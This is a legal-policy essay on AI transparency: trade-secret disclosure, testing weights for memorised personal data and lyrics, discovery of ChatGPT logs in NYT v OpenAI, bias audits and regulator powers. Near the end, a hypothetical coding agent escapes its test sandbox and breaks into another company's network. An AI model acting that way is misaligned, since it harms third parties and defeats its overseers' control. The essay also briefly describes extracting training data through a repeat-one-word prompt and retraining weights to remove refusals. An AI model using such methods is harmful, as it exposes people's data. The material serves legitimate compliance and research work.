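The safest way to protect a disclosure law from this claim is to exempt trade secrets, as California did in SB 53, its law on safety reports by the largest developers. Hattingh expects such laws to survive challenges more easily but warns that the exemption creates other problems. An obvious one is that the company decides, at least at first, what counts as secret. Oregon's drug price law avoids this by requiring companies to report everything to a state agency, which publishes the information unless it is a trade secret. This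 system costs more to run, but an official sees the material before anyone withholds it from the public.

A legislature that wants full publication can still reduce the risk:

- It can apply the law only to models released after a fixed date, so that every developer knows the terms before it releases one.
- It can specify the detail required, as the EU template does.
- It can state the law's purpose in the text. AB 2013 doesn't, so the two sides argued over what legislators and lobbyists had wanted.
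- It can ask for facts and avoid asking companies to explain or defend their choices.

### Describing a secret in order to protect it

A company that wants a court to protect a secret has to identify it, and court filings are normally public. This may be why xAI wrote about what "some" developers do. But American courts can let a party file sensitive evidence under seal, so that only the judge and the other side see it. The procedure for secrecy claims in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* serves the same purpose in the EU.

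Filing secrets under seal is less risky for xAI than for most companies, because its opponent, California, doesn't compete with it. In an ordinary trade secret case, the opponent is often a competitor, whose lawyers learn exactly what the company wants to hide. The developer with the airline contract could give the judge and California's lawyers the airlines' names under seal, and file a public version that refers only to "a supplier of industrial records". The judge could then rule on an actual secret without publishing it.

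## Checking whether weights contain personal data or copyrighted works

Publishing weights can raise problems beyond trade secrets because the weights may contain a customer's address or the lyrics of a song. Sharing them could then disclose personal data, which needs a legal basis, or copy a protected work, which needs a licence or an exception. The developer has to check before publishing because it can't recall copies that others have downloaded.

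Suppose researchers ask the Dublin company to publish the weights of its customer-service model, which it trained on news articles, 40,000 customer records and a licensed code library.

### How memorisation arises and how to test for it

During training, a language model predicts the next word or part of a word in a text, and the training program adjusts the weights slightly to make the right answer more likely. Over billions of examples, this mostly teaches the model general patterns, such as how English speakers phrase a question. But if the same passage appears hundreds of times, the adjustments accumulate until the model has memorised it and can continue it from its first few words. Popular song lyrics are likely to be memorised because so many websites carry them. Large models can also memorise text that appears only a few times in the training data.

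Nobody can search the weights for a memorised sentence, so a checker has to make the model produce it. For the basic test, the checker must already have the text. They might give the model the first 50 words of a news article and compare its next 50 words with the original. They repeat the prompt many times, because the model picks words partly at random, and turn off web search so that the system can't look the article up. They then try articles published after the developer last collected training data. If the model continues those equally well, it is probably just predicting common phrases.

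Personal details need more care, because a model may guess a common street name correctly without having memorised it. To test for memorisation, a developer can add an invented customer with a random nine-digit account number to the data before training. There are a billion such numbers, so a model that gives the right one when prompted with the invented name has almost certainly memorised it.

A model's refusal to reproduce personal data or copyrighted works is weak evidence that its weights don't contain them. In 2023, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues got ChatGPT to produce passages of its training data, including contact details, by asking it to repeat a single word forever. Ordinary questions seldom produced such passages. Anyone who has a model's weights can also retrain it to stop refusing.

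### When weights count as anonymous

In July 2024, Hamburg's data protection authority argued that a language model stores no personal data, because its weights hold only statistical relationships between fragments of words. But five months later, the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's national authorities, wrote in its *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024) that personal data can remain "absorbed" in the weights in mathematical form. It told authorities to assess models case by case, mainly by whether anyone can extract the data.

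A model designed to supply personal data from its training set, such as one that imitates a particular person's voice, is not anonymous. Any other model trained on personal data has to meet two conditions for every person in that data:

1. There is only an insignificant likelihood that someone could extract the person's data directly from the model.
2. There is only an insignificant likelihood that someone could obtain it through queries, deliberately or by accident.

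The assessment covers every means that the developer or anyone else, including someone who obtains the model without permission, is reasonably likely to use. A filter that removes addresses from a chatbot's answers helps with the second condition but not the first, and someone who downloads the weights can leave the filter out. The EDPB accepts that authorities may expect different levels of testing for a public model and for one that only employees can use.

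The developer has to supply the evidence. If its records do not let an authority confirm that it took effective measures, the authority can find a breach of the GDPR's accountability duty, even if nobody has yet extracted any data.

### The three criteria in the 2026 draft

The EDPB's *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026) give a more detailed test for all kinds of data, including AI models. The Board adopted them as a draft on 7 July 2026, and the public consultation ran until 30 October, according to Inside Privacy (2026). They contain three criteria:

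- **No Record Isolation:** the data contains no unique combination of attributes that relates to one person.
- **No Linkage:** nobody can link a record to another record about the same person in a different dataset, as a commentary called *Anonymisation After SRB* summarises it.
- **No Inference:** nobody can draw a "specific and meaningful" inference from the data.

Data that meets all three criteria is anonymous. If it fails one, it may still be anonymous, but the developer has to investigate further. Weights usually contain no separate records, so most cases will depend on the third criterion.

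An inference is specific if it concerns one identifiable person. To be meaningful, it must also be liable to affect that person's rights and interests, depend on the data under test, and be unavailable from general knowledge or from data about the wider population. The Dublin company's model might use the fact that most people in a certain suburb pay by direct debit to predict that a customer there does too. This prediction doesn't make the weights personal data, even if it is correct.

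The EDPB suggests testing whether an answer depends on one customer's record by comparing two versions of the data, one of which leaves that customer out. If the model gives a customer's address only when her record was in the training set, the weights relate to her. Testing 40,000 customers individually would be impractical for a large model because each test requires retraining, so a developer would have to leave out a few hundred records at once or rely on invented customers.

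A method that works against a single person can be enough to make the data personal, but its results have to be reliable. If the model gives 100 different addresses for a customer and one happens to be right, an attacker can't tell which one. The attacker could infer her real address if 90 of the 100 answers gave it. The EDPB also treats a mixed dataset as personal data unless its holder handles the personal and anonymous parts separately. Nobody can divide weights that way, so one recoverable address probably brings the whole file under the GDPR.

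*Anonymisation After SRB* calls the draft "a good legal map but a poor engineering standard". That seems fair, because a developer can learn from the draft what to investigate but not how many prompts to try or what leak rate counts as insignificant. The commentary also objects to the draft's long list of possible attackers, which runs from neighbours to foreign intelligence agencies. The objection is stronger for weights on a guarded university computer than for weights on a public website, where any of those people could download them.

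### Why a recipient may get a different answer

The same weights can be personal data for the developer and anonymous for someone else. The draft takes this principle from *EDPS v SRB* (C-413/23 P), the Court of Justice's 2025 ruling on comments an EU body sent to Deloitte. The recipient's position and its relationship with the developer both matter.

If the Dublin company hires a testing firm that works on its instructions, the firm is a processor, meaning an organisation that handles data on another's behalf. The EDPB would then assess the weights from the company's position, even if the firm could not identify anybody. A university lab that chooses its own research questions gets a separate assessment. It has no list of the company's customers, so the weights might be anonymous for the lab. But a lab that specialises in extracting memorised data would find it hard to claim that the weights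 are anonymous, because it has the means to extract that data.

The company could require the lab to promise by contract not to extract anything from the weights. This promise may support technical protections, but the EDPB does not treat it as equivalent to a legal prohibition, because the parties can change or ignore a contract. If the lab is reasonably likely to pass the weights to someone who may be able to identify people, the weights are personal data for that transfer and, indirectly, for the lab. *Anonymisation After SRB* argues that the EDPB gives too little credit to audited research environments, which combine contracts with access controls and logging. There is a good case for giving them more, since preventing the lab from copying the weights also prevents it from passing them on.

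Publication removes most of these distinctions. The company would have to consider anyone who might download the model, including people with their own customer lists. As in *EDPS v SRB*, it would still have duties to its customers, whatever the recipient's position.

In November 2025, the European Commission proposed a change to the GDPR that could affect this. The proposal, part of the Digital Omnibus, would add two rules to the definition of personal data. Information would not be personal for an organisation that has no reasonably likely means of identifying the person, and it would not become personal merely because a later recipient could identify them. The second rule would conflict with the EDPB's draft position on onward transfers. In February 2026, the EDPB and the European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees EU institutions, opposed the change in a joint opinion. The member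 states' October position keeps the existing definition, which applies unless they and the Parliament agree to change it.

### Memorised lyrics in Munich

In copyright law, which has no equivalent of anonymity, the question is whether the weights contain a copy of a work. Courts in Munich and London answered it differently within a week of each other.

In *GEMA v OpenAI*, the German music collecting society GEMA sued over the lyrics of nine songs, which it had got ChatGPT to reproduce with simple prompts. On 11 November 2025 the Munich Regional Court found that GPT-4 and GPT-4o contained the lyrics in reproducible form. The court compared the answers with the lyrics in the training data and ruled out coincidence because the texts were too long and complex. It rejected OpenAI's arguments that its models do not store specific data and that users are responsible for what they prompt. Particle.news'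 *Munich Court Rules ChatGPT Violated Copyright Over German Song Lyrics* reports that the court ordered OpenAI to stop reproducing the lyrics, pay damages and disclose information about its training.

The same court went further on 31 July 2026 in *GEMA v Suno*, a case about an AI music generator. According to Morrison Foerster's *Munich Regional Court Finds Unlicensed AI Music Training Infringing*, nobody disputed that Suno had trained on the songs in the case, and simple prompts produced recognisable versions of them. JUVE Patent reports that the similarities were too extensive and specific to be coincidental. The court compared the model to JPEG and MP3 files, which discard some detail but still hold a copy (The Freelance's *German court finds ‘AI’ outfit liable for copyright*, 2026).

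In the Suno ruling, the court held that the EU exception for text and data mining did not cover the memorised songs. It also held that keeping the finished model on servers in Germany was itself an infringement, as Complete Music Update explains. On that reasoning, a researcher who downloads a model containing a memorised song to a computer in Munich makes another copy of the song.

### The missing copy in London

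*Getty v Stability AI*, decided on 4 November 2025, concerned the image generator Stable Diffusion. The photo agency Getty Images originally claimed that the model's training and outputs infringed copyright. Hogan Lovells' *Getty Images (US) Inc v. Stability AI Ltd (High Court)* notes that Getty dropped those claims by trial, having accepted that there was no evidence of training in the UK. Its remaining copyright claim was for secondary infringement, which covers importing or dealing in infringing copies that someone else made.

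To win, Getty had to show that the model was an "article" and an "infringing copy", that Stability had imported it or dealt in it, and that Stability knew or had reason to believe it was infringing. The claim failed because Mrs Justice Joanna Smith found that the weights did not store Getty's works and were "purely the product of the patterns and features" learned in training (quoted by the European Audiovisual Observatory).

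The Freelance sees a direct contradiction between the two courts, and their general descriptions of what training does are contradictory. But the evidence was very different. The Munich judges could compare songs with outputs that closely resembled them. The London judge no longer had a copyright claim about outputs to decide, and Getty's remaining argument did not depend on finding a stored picture. An English court could still find that another model contains a copy if a claimant prompts that model and gets a whole lyric back.

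### What the file sizes prove

The London figures help explain the judge's conclusion. Stable Diffusion's training images totaled about 220 terabytes (220,000 gigabytes), and its weights were 3.44 gigabytes. The images therefore took up about 64,000 times as much space as the weights.

If the average image was 100 kilobytes, there were about 2.2 billion images, and the weights had room for roughly 1.6 bytes per image. One letter of plain text takes a byte. Even a 5-kilobyte thumbnail of every image would require 11 terabytes, over 3,000 times the size of the weights, so the model can't contain a recognisable copy of every image.

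But an average can't show whether a model memorised a particular work. A hundred of those images at full size would take 10 megabytes, or 0.3% of the model's size. Nine song lyrics of 2,000 characters each would take 18 kilobytes, or about 0.0005%. A model could memorise all of these and still be 64,000 times smaller than its training set. The calculation doesn't show that Stable Diffusion memorised anything either, because weights do not set aside space for individual files. A developer can use the calculation to rebut a claim that its model is a compressed archive of all its training data, but would need to test the model to rebut a claim about one photograph.

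### The appeals

None of these rulings has settled the law. OpenAI's appeal was still pending in August 2026, according to Simmons & Simmons' *GEMA v Suno AI* (2026), and the Suno judgment was not final when the court announced it, according to *KI-Urteil* (2026). No appeal ruling in either case appears to be public.

The High Court in London gave Getty permission to appeal in December 2025 because of the "potentially far-reaching ramifications" for AI models and software (Tobitt, 2025). Getty argues that an "infringing copy" doesn't have to contain an actual copy. The case went to the Court of Appeal in 2026 (Pinsent Masons, *Why Getty’s appeal won’t address all UK AI copyright questions*), which does not appear to have published a judgment.

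If Getty wins, the risk could be wider in the UK than in Germany. A model trained abroad on copyrighted pictures might be an infringing copy even if it had memorised none of them, so a test that found no memorisation would not show that the model was safe to distribute. If Getty loses, a claimant with good evidence of memorisation could still bring a different case.

The EU's Court of Justice may rule on what models produce before it rules on what they contain. Law360's *AI Developers Get Warning Shot With EU Google Opinion* reports that an adviser to the court has suggested Google could be liable for Gemini responses that infringe copyright. Such a ruling would matter most to companies that run chatbots, and would not necessarily decide whether a downloaded file of weights is a copy of copyrighted works.

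### Testing a model before release

The Dublin company can take these steps before it decides whether to publish:

1. **Test the version that recipients will get.** The company should remove any filters and web search that it would not publish with the weights, and try retraining the model to stop refusing.
2. **Choose the likeliest leaks.** These include articles that many sites copied, records that appear more than once, and distinctive passages of the licensed code.
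3. **Try several methods.** Besides prompting with names and opening words, the EDPB lists tests that try to reconstruct training examples or establish whether somebody's data was in the training set.
4. **Compare the results with controls.** The invented customers and later articles show how often the model guesses correctly.
5. **Ask someone outside the training team to repeat the test.** They may try prompts that the developers did not think of.

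The company should test all 40,000 customer records, not just a sample, since a program can send the prompts automatically. If it tests a random 3,000 and finds no leak, it can be about 95% confident that fewer than one record in 1,000 would leak under the same test. But nearly 40 customers' records could still leak, and the EDPB's conditions apply to each of those customers.

For articles, the company must decide how long a match must be to count. In *Infopaq* (2009), the Court of Justice held that copyright can protect even an 11-word extract if it expresses the author's own creativity. A match of 11 ordinary words may not meet that test, so a lawyer should review short matches.

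The company should record:

- the exact version of the model, the prompts, the settings and the number of attempts;
- who ran each test, when, and with what results, including the failures;
- the source of each part of the training data, with web addresses, and what the company did to remove personal data;
- the attackers it considered and the reasons it ruled any of them out;
- any advice from its data protection officer;
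- the remaining risks that it disclosed to recipients.

Most of this list comes from the EDPB, but the same records would help in a copyright case. They could also hurt the company. A log of the model reciting a song is good evidence for the songwriter, and a British recipient who has read the log could hardly deny knowing about the copy. This gives companies a reason not to test, but avoiding tests is a poor strategy under the GDPR, because a company without test records can't demonstrate that its model is anonymous.

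### Choices after a positive result

If the tests find memorised material, the company still has several options:

| Choice | What it achieves | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the material and retrain | Can solve both problems | The cost, and copies that the search missed |
| Adjust the finished model to suppress the text | Reduces leaks in ordinary use | The text may still be recoverable from the weights |
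| Obtain a licence or rely on a legal basis | Can make sharing lawful | The licence must cover every recipient, and people may object to the use of their data |
| Keep the weights and offer a filtered service | Limits who can attack the model, and how | The company still holds the material itself |
| Let researchers work on the company's computers | Keeps copies from leaving | The company decides who gets access |

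Retraining is the best choice for the customer records. The company could try to rely on its legitimate interest in publishing the model, but it would have to show that publishing requires the data and that customers' interests do not override its own. A woman who gave her address for a delivery would not expect thousands of strangers to be able to extract it from a model. The model can still learn to answer customers if the addresses are removed from the conversations it is trained on.

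The company should also remove the licensed code, unless the software house agrees to its release. A few memorised news articles may be easier to handle, since the company can delete the repeated copies before retraining or ask the publishers for a licence. After any retraining, it has to test again, because the new model may have memorised other texts.

Developers can also reduce memorisation during training. The Apertus team trained its first models with a method that skips some words in each passage when adjusting the weights. It skips the same words whenever the passage reappears, so training never covers the whole text. The team reported that this strongly suppressed word-for-word recall while preserving performance on other tasks.

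### Open weights and independent research

The legal uncertainty burdens developers that publish weights more than those that only sell access to a chatbot. When someone finds a leak, a chatbot company can add a filter, while an open developer can post a corrected version but can't remove the old one from other people's computers. The uncertainty may therefore discourage open releases, which give outside researchers the most freedom because they can inspect and retrain a downloaded model without asking its developer.

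Researchers who download a model take on some of the risk. Those in Germany have more reason to worry about copyright, at least until the appeals end, although neither Munich case concerned a researcher studying another developer's model. Under the GDPR, an organisation that deploys a model containing personal data should make an appropriate check that the developer did not train it unlawfully. The EDPB expects this check to cover the source of the data and any court's or authority's finding against the developer. Researchers should make and record the same check, and avoid publishing any personal details they extract. If the developer has made the model truly anonymous, unlawful training should not by itself make later use of the model unlawful under the GDPR.

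A developer may also cite privacy or copyright when it refuses to share weights. The researcher should ask which personal data or copyrighted works the developer found in them, with which tests, and in which version of the model. It isn't enough for the developer to say that it trained on personal data, because the EDPB requires an assessment of the particular model. If the tests do find such material, that may rule out publishing the weights but still allow supervised access on the developer's own computers. For a study of dialect bias, the developer could offer a version retrained without customer records. A study of memorisation is harder to accommodate because the researchers need the version that contains the data.

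A model that passes these tests today may fail them later. The EDPB expects AI agents to make extraction cheaper and faster, and anonymous weights become personal data if the likelihood of identification is no longer insignificant. The EDPB recommends periodic reassessment where possible, but *Anonymisation After SRB* points out that the draft does not specify how often, or who is responsible after the data has passed to others. The original developer of a model with thousands of downloads could repeat the tests and warn users, but would have no practical way to make them delete their copies.

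## Handing training data and user chats to a court or auditor

A company that refuses to show researchers its training data may still have to show it to an opponent in an American lawsuit. During discovery, a stage before trial, each side can demand documents, data and sworn answers from the other. Federal rules allow demands for anything relevant to a claim or defence, if the burden is proportionate to the needs of the case. Trade secrets and personal data aren't exempt, though a protective order can restrict their use.

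The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft for copyright infringement in December 2023, and a New York court now handles the case together with claims by other publishers and authors. The training data could show whether OpenAI used the publishers' articles, and users' chats could show how often ChatGPT repeats them. In *GEMA v OpenAI*, the claimant entered its own prompts into ChatGPT, but that method cannot show what other users received.

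### The inspection room in San Francisco

OpenAI told the court in September 2024 that it had no tools to search its training data efficiently. Instead, it offered the publishers a "sandbox", a single room in San Francisco with laptops where their lawyers and experts could run their own searches. Law360's *Order Lays Out Security Details For ChatGPT Discovery* (2024) describes a similar arrangement in a California case, with a secure room and a computer cut off from the internet. This kind of arrangement protects trade secrets well because nobody leaves with a copy, but the visitors depend on the developer's equipment.

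That dependence soon caused trouble. The Times and the other publishers, filing together as the News Plaintiffs (2026), say that they had nearly a dozen disruptions in the first week and that OpenAI refused to install some of their software and shut down searches in progress. In November 2024 they lost their programs and search results on one of the two virtual machines they were using, and they blamed OpenAI's engineers. But according to OpenAI's *Reporting the facts about the New York Times’ lawsuit*, the publishers asked for a settings change that wiped the folder structure on a temporary drive, and they only had to rerun their searches.

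The publishers had spent more than 150 hours on the work, according to Cen, Ismael and Zheng (2026) in *Barriers to Evidence in AI-Related Cases and the Privatization of Proof*. Without the folder structure, they could not tell from the recovered results where OpenAI had used their articles.

OpenAI then took over most of the searching and would look for the publishers' web addresses and six-word sequences from their articles. This is much less work for the publishers, but it misses some copies. A rewrite that changes every sixth word contains none of the original six-word sequences, and a search for the publishers' addresses may miss articles republished on other sites.

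In July 2026 the News Plaintiffs asked the court to punish OpenAI for its conduct in discovery. They allege that OpenAI told the court it could not readily search for their articles when it had already done so in an internal effort called Project Giraffe. OpenAI replied in August that the plaintiffs were trying to "rewrite history" (MLex, *OpenAI says news outlets’ sanctions motion seeks to ‘rewrite history’*, 2026). No ruling on the motion appears to be public. Whoever is right, a party negotiating an inspection should first ask the developer to state under oath which searches it has already run and which tools it used.

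### Keeping chats that users had deleted

ChatGPT logs were harder to deal with because they contain the words of people who had nothing to do with the case, and because OpenAI was deleting some of the logs. In January 2025 the publishers asked Magistrate Judge Ona Wang, who handles evidence disputes in the case, to make OpenAI keep them all. She refused, but asked whether OpenAI could separate or anonymise the chats that users wanted deleted.

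By May OpenAI still had not said whether it would. Wang's *Order* (2025) of 13 May required it to keep and segregate all the chats it would otherwise delete, even where a user or a privacy law called for deletion. The next day OpenAI (2025) wrote to the judge, objecting that the order made it disregard its legal and contractual commitments to hundreds of millions of people. Wang answered at a hearing that the order was "not forever" and that the data would not become public (Bloomberg, *Judge Seeks to Allay OpenAI Privacy Concerns in Copyright Case*, 2025).

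She was concerned that people who used ChatGPT to get around a paywall might delete the evidence. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Fails To Pare Back Order To Preserve User Data* (2025) reports that District Judge Sidney Stein upheld the order in June and called this a "permissible inference". The inference was still a guess about how people behave, and the court arranged to test it.

Under the *Proposed Order Re: Conversation Data Sampling* (2025), OpenAI would draw five million records from all the chats in one month, and another five million from only those that users had not deleted or marked as temporary. It would search both samples for the publishers' names, their web domains and the word "paywall", and give the publishers' outside lawyers the number of hits but none of the text.

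This protects users well, but it detects differences poorly because one sample mixes deleted and retained chats. If 10% of chats were deleted and these mentioned the publishers twice as often as the rest, the mixed sample would show only 10% more hits than retained chats alone. Comparing deleted chats directly with retained ones would show the twofold difference. OpenAI ran a sampling exercise, but the result is redacted in the public version of the News Plaintiffs' motion. According to Cen and colleagues, the preservation order ended in September 2025, except for accounts linked to particular domains.

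### How large a sample the publishers needed

The publishers first proposed a sample of 1.4 billion chats, then asked the court for 120 million, and finally accepted OpenAI's offer of 20 million. They had estimated that between 0.001% and 0.006% of chats were relevant to their claims, which comes to between 200 and 1,200 in the final sample. At the lower rate, and assuming a properly random sample, the sizes compare as follows:

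| Sample | Relevant chats expected | Margin of error (95% confidence) |
|---|---|---|
| 5 million | 50 | ±28% |
| 20 million | 200 | ±14% |
| 120 million | 1,200 | ±6% |
| 1.4 billion | 14,000 | ±2% |

Increasing the sample from 20 million to 120 million conversations would have exposed six times as many and cut the error by a little more than half. For estimating how often ChatGPT repeats articles, 20 million was a reasonable compromise. A larger sample would have been more useful for finding rare examples.

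OpenAI then argued that it should hand over only chats that matched agreed search terms. In a second *Order* on 7 November 2025, Wang told it to produce all 20 million chats after removing identifying details. She found that OpenAI had not explained why de-identification and the protective order were inadequate. She also relied on a California case in which Anthropic had to give music publishers a whole sample of five million records.

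In its formal objection, OpenAI (2025) drew a fair distinction, answering that Anthropic had offered its sample voluntarily, so the California court never weighed users' privacy. OpenAI also cited *SEC v. Rajaratnam* (2010), in which a federal appeals court in New York reversed an order to hand over thousands of wiretapped conversations without first selecting the relevant ones. The appeals court held that a protective order would not sufficiently protect the people recorded.

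Stein rejected the objection on 5 January 2026. Data Privacy and Security Insider's *When Chats Become Evidence* (2026) lists the three safeguards that had satisfied Wang: the reduction from tens of billions of chats to 20 million, de-identification, and the protective order. The National Law Review (2026) reports that Stein distinguished the wiretap case because ChatGPT users had submitted their messages voluntarily. This is the weaker part of the reasoning, because users who knew that OpenAI would receive their messages had no reason to expect that a newspaper's lawyers would too.

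The relevance argument is stronger. Stein agreed with Wang that chats containing no copied articles could still bear on OpenAI's fair use defence (*News orgs win fight to access 20M ChatGPT logs*). If OpenAI argues that people rarely use ChatGPT in place of a newspaper, the publishers need ordinary chats to test that. Search terms would also miss a chat that reproduces an article without naming its source. But the publishers could probably have tested claims about ordinary use on a much smaller random sample and used search terms on the remaining chats.

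Stein could overturn Wang's orders only if they were "clearly erroneous" or "contrary to law", and the ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation* quotes his finding that they were neither. Another judge could weigh the same interests differently. In *Nichols v. Noom* (2021), a judge in the same court ordered search terms for users' chats with an automated weight-loss coach.

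Wang went further in March 2026 and ordered OpenAI to produce 88 million more logs, from before the company added a filter that blocks copied text (Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President’s Diary in IP Suit* (2026)). Those logs matter because later chats are poor evidence of how often the model would repeat articles without the filter.

### What de-identification removes

De-identification software masks names, email addresses, phone numbers and similar details, but it is much worse at masking personal circumstances that reveal who someone is. If a user writes that she is the only vet on a small island, takes medication for depression and plans to leave her husband in June, anyone who knows the island can identify her without her name. OpenAI pointed to a case from 2006, when AOL published the searches of 650,000 users without their names and two New York Times reporters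 identified one of them.

Masking too much can hide evidence. OpenAI delivered the 20 million chats in December 2025 with more than 19 billion redactions made by an AI tool. The News Plaintiffs report that Wang put the number at over a thousand per chat and called the material "unusable". News articles are full of names, dates and places, so a tool that masks all of these can hide the copying that the court wants to measure. The parties should test the software on a few hundred chats, including some with known copies of articles, before running it on millions.

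The News Plaintiffs also allege that OpenAI changed the sample they had chosen, replacing more than a million chats because it had deleted the originals and another 731,402 because of a processing error. These substitutions could skew the sample if the missing chats were atypical, and the court had worried that deleted chats were different from the rest.

The protective order covers any private information that remains after de-identification. Its strictest label restricts material to a party's outside lawyers, and OpenAI says it also limits copying and printing. But a protective order binds only the people who receive the data, and that group can grow. By November 2025, other claimants in the combined litigation had asked to inspect the same 20 million chats.

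### Chats from users in the EU

The proposed sampling test covered only people OpenAI reasonably believed were in the United States. The preservation order had no such limit. No public ruling appears to explain whether the 20 million chats include EU users' chats or how the GDPR applies to them.

The GDPR lets a company keep data despite a deletion request if it needs the data for legal claims, and send data abroad when a legal claim makes that necessary. But under Article 48, a foreign court's order isn't enforceable by itself unless an international agreement supports it. OpenAI could plausibly use the exceptions for legal claims to justify sending the few hundred relevant chats, but it would struggle to show that sending the other 99.99% was necessary.

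Parties can often avoid the conflict by leaving EU users out of the sample, unless the dispute concerns European languages or customers.

### Why claimants often fail to get the evidence

Most claimants, unlike the Times, cannot afford years of litigation. Cen and colleagues examined 13 cases or groups of cases about AI and older automated systems, including disputes over housing, benefits, immigration, recruitment and copyright. They found these by starting from well-known cases and following citations and news reports, so their results show how disclosure fails but not how often it does across AI lawsuits.

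The one complete count covers proceedings in which defendants asked for the source code of TrueAllele, a program that analyses DNA mixtures for criminal trials. Courts refused in 21 of 24. In *Chubbs* (2015), a California court thought that published descriptions and validation studies were enough. A New Jersey court disagreed in *Pickett* (2021), noting that the program's developer had written six of the seven peer-reviewed studies.

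The defence in *Pickett* also cited FST, a similar program, as an example of what descriptions can miss. Experts who examined FST's code found that it left out some genetic data in a way that could overstate the likelihood of guilt, and nothing in the program's documentation revealed this.

A claimant must explain why they need the evidence but often can't until they have seen it, which Cen and colleagues call a "Catch-22". Developers argue that a general description is enough, that a human made the final decision, that the material is secret or private, or that a search would cost too much. Even a claimant who wins access may lack the expertise, computing power and software to use the evidence. In the Houston teachers' case, an expert received part of the source code under a protective order but still could not reproduce the scores.

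Sometimes the test records a requester wants never existed. In *K.W. v. Armstrong*, people with disabilities obtained full access to the tool Idaho used to set their care budgets and learned that the state had never tested it for accuracy or bias. Requesters should always ask for test records, because a developer that has none must admit it, and that admission is useful.

The study proposes a three-step test for judges:

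1. **Need.** The claimant cannot prove the claim with what they have, but could with the developer's level of access.
2. **Proportionality.** The judge identifies the least access that would reproduce the basis of the claim, and divides its benefit to the claimant by its risk to the developer. The requested access must have at least as high a ratio.
3. **Alternatives.** The developer can offer something less risky if it would serve the claimant's purpose equally well.

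The third step is the most useful, because a developer that objects to releasing its weights might let the claimant query the model instead. The second step is hard to apply because benefit and risk have no common unit. It can also exclude valuable evidence. If the minimum access has a benefit of 10 and a risk of 2, its benefit-to-risk ratio is 5. A larger request with a benefit of 40 and a risk of 10 has a ratio of 4 and fails, although the claimant would learn far more from it.

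Under the third step, a developer could also keep its secret and accept an adverse inference, which lets the judge or jury assume that the withheld evidence would have hurt the developer's case. American courts already use such inferences when a party destroys evidence. The News Plaintiffs want a similar remedy in which the court finds that ChatGPT's logs contain "substantial and systematic" copying and bars OpenAI from arguing otherwise. This can be fair to a claimant, but it doesn't replace a safety test, because a court can assume that a medical chatbot gives dangerous advice without anyone learning which questions trigger it.

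### Using sensitive data to test for bias

An auditor checking a recruitment system for ethnic bias may find that the company doesn't know its applicants' ethnicity, and the GDPR generally prohibits using such data. The ban covers "special categories" of data, which include ethnic origin, health, religion and sexual orientation, but not age or sex. Guessing ethnicity from surnames doesn't avoid the ban, because the Court of Justice has held that data that reveals such facts indirectly can also be covered.

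Article 10(5) of the AI Act created an exception for providers of high-risk systems, where using the data was strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. The provider also had to meet these conditions:

- other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not do the job;
- technical limits prevent reuse, and the provider applies up-to-date security and privacy measures such as pseudonymisation;
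- only authorised people bound by confidentiality have access, and the provider documents that access;
- no other party receives or accesses the data;
- the provider deletes the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first;
- its records explain why it needed sensitive data and why other data would not have been enough.

The 2026 AI Omnibus moved this permission to a new Article 4a. The permission now also covers organisations that use high-risk systems, and providers and users of other AI systems and models, so a chatbot developer can rely on it. The Commission had proposed relaxing the standard from "strictly necessary" to "necessary", but Parliament and the member states restored the stricter one.

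The ban on access by other parties complicates independent audits. An auditor who works on the company's computers and under its instructions might count as part of the company's operation, but the ban's wording makes it risky to rely on that. It is safer for the auditor to write the test and the company's authorised staff to run it, so that the auditor sees only totals for each group. The auditor then has to trust that the staff used the right records.

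Before using any real person's ethnicity, the company should try pairs of invented applications that differ only in the applicant's name. These can reveal direct discrimination, but are less likely to reveal that the system marks people down for attending certain schools or taking career breaks, which may affect one group more than another. If the company can show that the invented applications miss such effects, it has a good argument that it needs the real data.

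### Choosing how to give access

A judge, auditor or developer can choose a method in this order:

1. Write down the disputed claim and the result that would settle it.
2. Ask whether tests on the running system could produce that result without exposing anyone's data.
3. If they could not, choose the smallest set of records that would, and remove identifying details that the test does not need.
4. If the remaining material is still too sensitive to copy, inspect it on the developer's premises.
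5. Try the method on a small set with known answers, and agree beforehand who pays if it fails.

| Method | Best use | Main weakness | Partial remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling | Estimating how often something happens | Misses rare events, and deletions can distort the sample | Fix the selection early and preserve the records at once |
| De-identification | Reading chats or applications | Leaves identifying stories, or masks the evidence | Check a small batch by hand |
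| On-site inspection | Searching secret or very large data sets | The developer controls the machines | Keep logs and back up the results each day |
| Tests run by the developer | Sensitive data that nobody else may see | The developer can choose favourable data or settings | Include hidden cases with known answers |

Most disputes need a combination of methods. To find out how often a medical chatbot recommends a dangerous dose, an auditor could have the developer search all its logs for drug names, then read a random sample of the matches with users' names removed. The auditor could also add a few invented conversations to the logs beforehand to check that the search finds them.

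Evidence under a protective order seldom reaches regulators or the public, because the recipients can normally use it only in that lawsuit, and many cases settle. Even the News Plaintiffs' public motion blacks out much of the testimony about what OpenAI could search. The FST code that helped the defendant in *Pickett* is an exception, because a federal court had ordered its disclosure in an earlier case. When the parties negotiate the protective order, a claimant who expects to find a danger to the public should ask for permission to report it to a regulator. Otherwise the regulator has to obtain the same evidence through its own powers, such as the Commission's confidential file procedure.

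## Giving a regulator access to weights and source code

The European Commission can get evidence from providers of general-purpose AI models without suing them. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able, mainly through its AI Office, to demand documents, test models, require changes and impose fines. Under a regulation it adopted in July, it can also demand access to the weights.

### From a request for information to a fine

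Suppose a provider with an annual turnover of €20 billion sells a coding agent, an AI system that carries out programming tasks on its own. During a test, the agent escapes from its isolated environment and breaks into another company's network.

The European Commission would probably start by requesting information under *Article 91* of the AI Act. It can ask for the documentation that providers must keep under Articles 53 and 55, and for anything else it needs to check compliance. Article 55 applies to models with systemic risk, the most advanced models, which could cause large-scale harm. The request must state its legal basis and purpose, specify the information, set a deadline, and list the fines for an incorrect, incomplete or misleading answer. Here the Commission might ask for the agent's activity logs and the provider's risk assessment. The provider's lawyers can reply, but the provider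 remains responsible for any mistakes.

The AI Office may hold a structured dialogue with a provider before it requests information, access or changes. The European Commission's question-and-answer page *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* describes technical compliance dialogues with providers as a "first tool of choice" and says the Office may use its formal powers if these are not enough. Talks are quicker, and engineers may explain more when they are not drafting evidence. But outsiders can't see what a provider promised, and it is unclear whether the fine for misleading information covers an answer given outside a formal request.

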